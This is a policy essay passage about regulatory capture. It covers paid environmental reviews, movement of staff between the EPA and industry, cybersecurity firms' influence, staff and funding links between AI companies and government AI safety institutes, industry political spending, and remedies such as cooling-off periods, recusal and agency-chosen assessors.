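Federal rules introduced in 1978 were meant to weaken this incentive. The developer could pay for an environmental impact statement, but the agency had to choose the consultant, and the consultant had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. Under these rules, the State Department chose a firm called ERM to prepare the statement for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and the pipeline's developer, TransCanada, paid for it. Environmental groups objected to ERM's earlier links with the oil and pipeline industry. The department's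 inspector general concluded in 2014 that officials had largely followed the rules in choosing ERM but could have told the public more.

Congress relaxed the rules in 2023 by amending the National Environmental Policy Act to let developers prepare environmental review documents themselves under an agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate each document and take responsibility for it, but it needs enough specialists to notice what a developer has left out. The EPA, for example, lost about a quarter of its employees in 2025.

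None of this shows that consultants' findings are wrong, but evidence from a neighbouring field is more worrying. Faggion cites a study which found that environmental and occupational health research was more likely to find no harm from a product when it had financial ties to companies that made, used or disposed of that product. Companies may have chosen safer products to study, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

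People have moved between the EPA and industry since the agency's early years. William Ruckelshaus, its first administrator, later worked for the timber company Weyerhaeuser. He returned to run the agency in 1983, after a scandal forced out President Reagan's first administrator, and did much to restore its reputation. He then led a large waste company. Andrew Wheeler's career looks similar on paper. He started at the EPA, became a lobbyist whose clients included the coal company Murray Energy, and ran the agency from 2019 to 2021, when it weakened several limits on coal plants. Wheeler's critics could point to those decisions, but he served a president who had promised to help the coal industry, and another administrator might well have made them too.

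### Security companies and their experts

Cybersecurity companies see attacks that governments don't, because they run software on millions of their customers' computers. This gives them influence over how officials understand the threat, even when they pay nobody. They also gain if people think the threat is large.

In 2009 the security company McAfee publicised an estimate that cybercrime cost the world $1 trillion a year. It then paid the think tank CSIS to study the question. CSIS published a much lower range in 2013, so McAfee's funding evidently didn't determine the result. But the funding did help steer a respected think tank towards studying the cost of cybercrime rather than, for instance, whether security products work. Hewlett's staff worried about this influence of company money when they proposed their cyber programme a year later.

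In a small field, the same people often hold several posts at once. Dmitri Alperovitch co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, set up a Washington think tank and paid for a cybersecurity institute at Johns Hopkins University. He also sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major hacks. About half its members came from private companies and other organisations outside government, and the board had no power to demand documents.

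In April 2024 the board published a severe report on Microsoft, even though its makeup seemed to make it easy to capture. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from getting into the email accounts of senior American officials, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Members with experience in industry probably knew better than most officials what a competent company would have done. But several of them came from Microsoft's competitors, so the report doesn't show that they would have been as hard on a practice that all their companies shared. The board had little chance to prove itself further, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

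### AI companies and the people who test their models

People move between AI companies and government in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at leading AI companies before the institute recruited them.

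The institutes probably could not have avoided hiring from AI companies. Very few people had trained or tested the largest AI models, and nearly all of them had learned to do it at a handful of companies. Without such people, an institute would have had to take the companies' word for what their models could do. The risk is that staff share assumptions with their former colleagues, for instance that building more powerful models is inevitable, and that they expect to return to the companies.

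Companies also pay for some of the research. The British institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, funds outside work on keeping AI systems under control. Its supporters include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, governments and charities. The institute also tests Anthropic's models, so it relies on a company it examines to help pay for its grants. Several companies run their own fellowships, which train people in the company's methods and often lead to a job there.

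Experts' need for access to companies' systems may influence them more than money does. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could in principle have refused further testing. So far this dependence doesn't seem to have stopped testers from publishing unfavorable results, though outsiders can't tell what they decided to leave out. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

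The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. The companies disagree about regulation, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the outcome. But both groups are spending AI industry money, and a member of Congress who fears it will be spent against them has a reason to ignore even independent expert staff.

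*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few firms make AI regulation unusually easy for the industry to capture. Lawmakers who know they don't understand the technology ask those who do, and the large technology companies that answer "are not disinterested". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a central AI regulator could be captured but expects pressure from many other groups too, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who may want rules that protect their work from AI. The two arguments are compatible, because a regulator that relied on AI companies for information about models could also rely on a medical association for information about AI in hospitals.

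### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

According to one theory of capture, companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in public comments on AI policy. They started with 40 federal proposals and requests for information that had led to some government response. After discarding very short and duplicate comments, they used AI models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

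In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. All groups cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations. The researchers conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory.

Besides submitting comments, companies can meet officials privately, and a comment that describes a company's own tests may contain valuable information without citing anything. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who especially valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company with unpublished data about its models could therefore persuade officials with a few paragraphs, where a university might need three pages of references. Still, the study shows that other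 groups are submitting a good deal of independent research, which officials can use if they have time to read it.

### Which rules help?

A cooling-off period limits what officials can do after they leave. For a year after leaving, senior US officials are barred by law from contacting their old department on behalf of a new employer, and longer bans apply to specific cases they handled. They can still take the job and advise their new colleagues on whom to call.

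There is good evidence that employers value former officials' contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their general knowledge of the Senate hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. A ban on contacting old colleagues is meant to stop former officials from selling such connections, but a one-year ban may only postpone the benefit if those colleagues stay longer.

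Longer bans would also put people off joining. An engineer might leave an AI company to spend a year in government, but probably not if it meant two years without suitable work afterwards. Governments could apply long bans only to officials who decide individual companies' cases, since junior fellows who draft briefings have much less to offer a company in return for a job. They could also pay those officials during the ban.

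Recusal, in which officials stay out of decisions that affect their own interests, works well when the conflict is narrow. An official with shares in one AI company can leave its case to a colleague, but one with investments across the industry would have very little left to do. In 2025 the White House dealt with this by giving ethics waivers to its AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings. Selling everything first would have resolved the conflict more fully, though it would also have made the job more expensive to accept.

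Higher pay makes it easier for experts to stay in government. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is a lot for a civil servant but far below what leading AI companies offer. No government is likely to match those offers, but higher pay could still keep some people who like the work and mainly want to afford a house. They would then have less reason to worry about what a future employer thinks of them.

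When a company has to pay for its own assessment, someone else can choose the assessor. The 1978 environmental rules gave that choice to the agency. This removes much of the incentive to be lenient, because the assessor needs to please the agency to be hired again. It would also have met Lemmens's objection to the commercial review boards. The agency needs some expertise of its own to choose well.

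Permanent technical staff can supply that expertise, as long as they don't depend on the industry for data or on one politician for their jobs. Congress had such a staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and wrote reports on everything from nuclear weapons to health care. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995 to save a little over $20 million a year, and members of Congress who wanted technical advice then had to rely more on agencies, think tanks and lobbyists.
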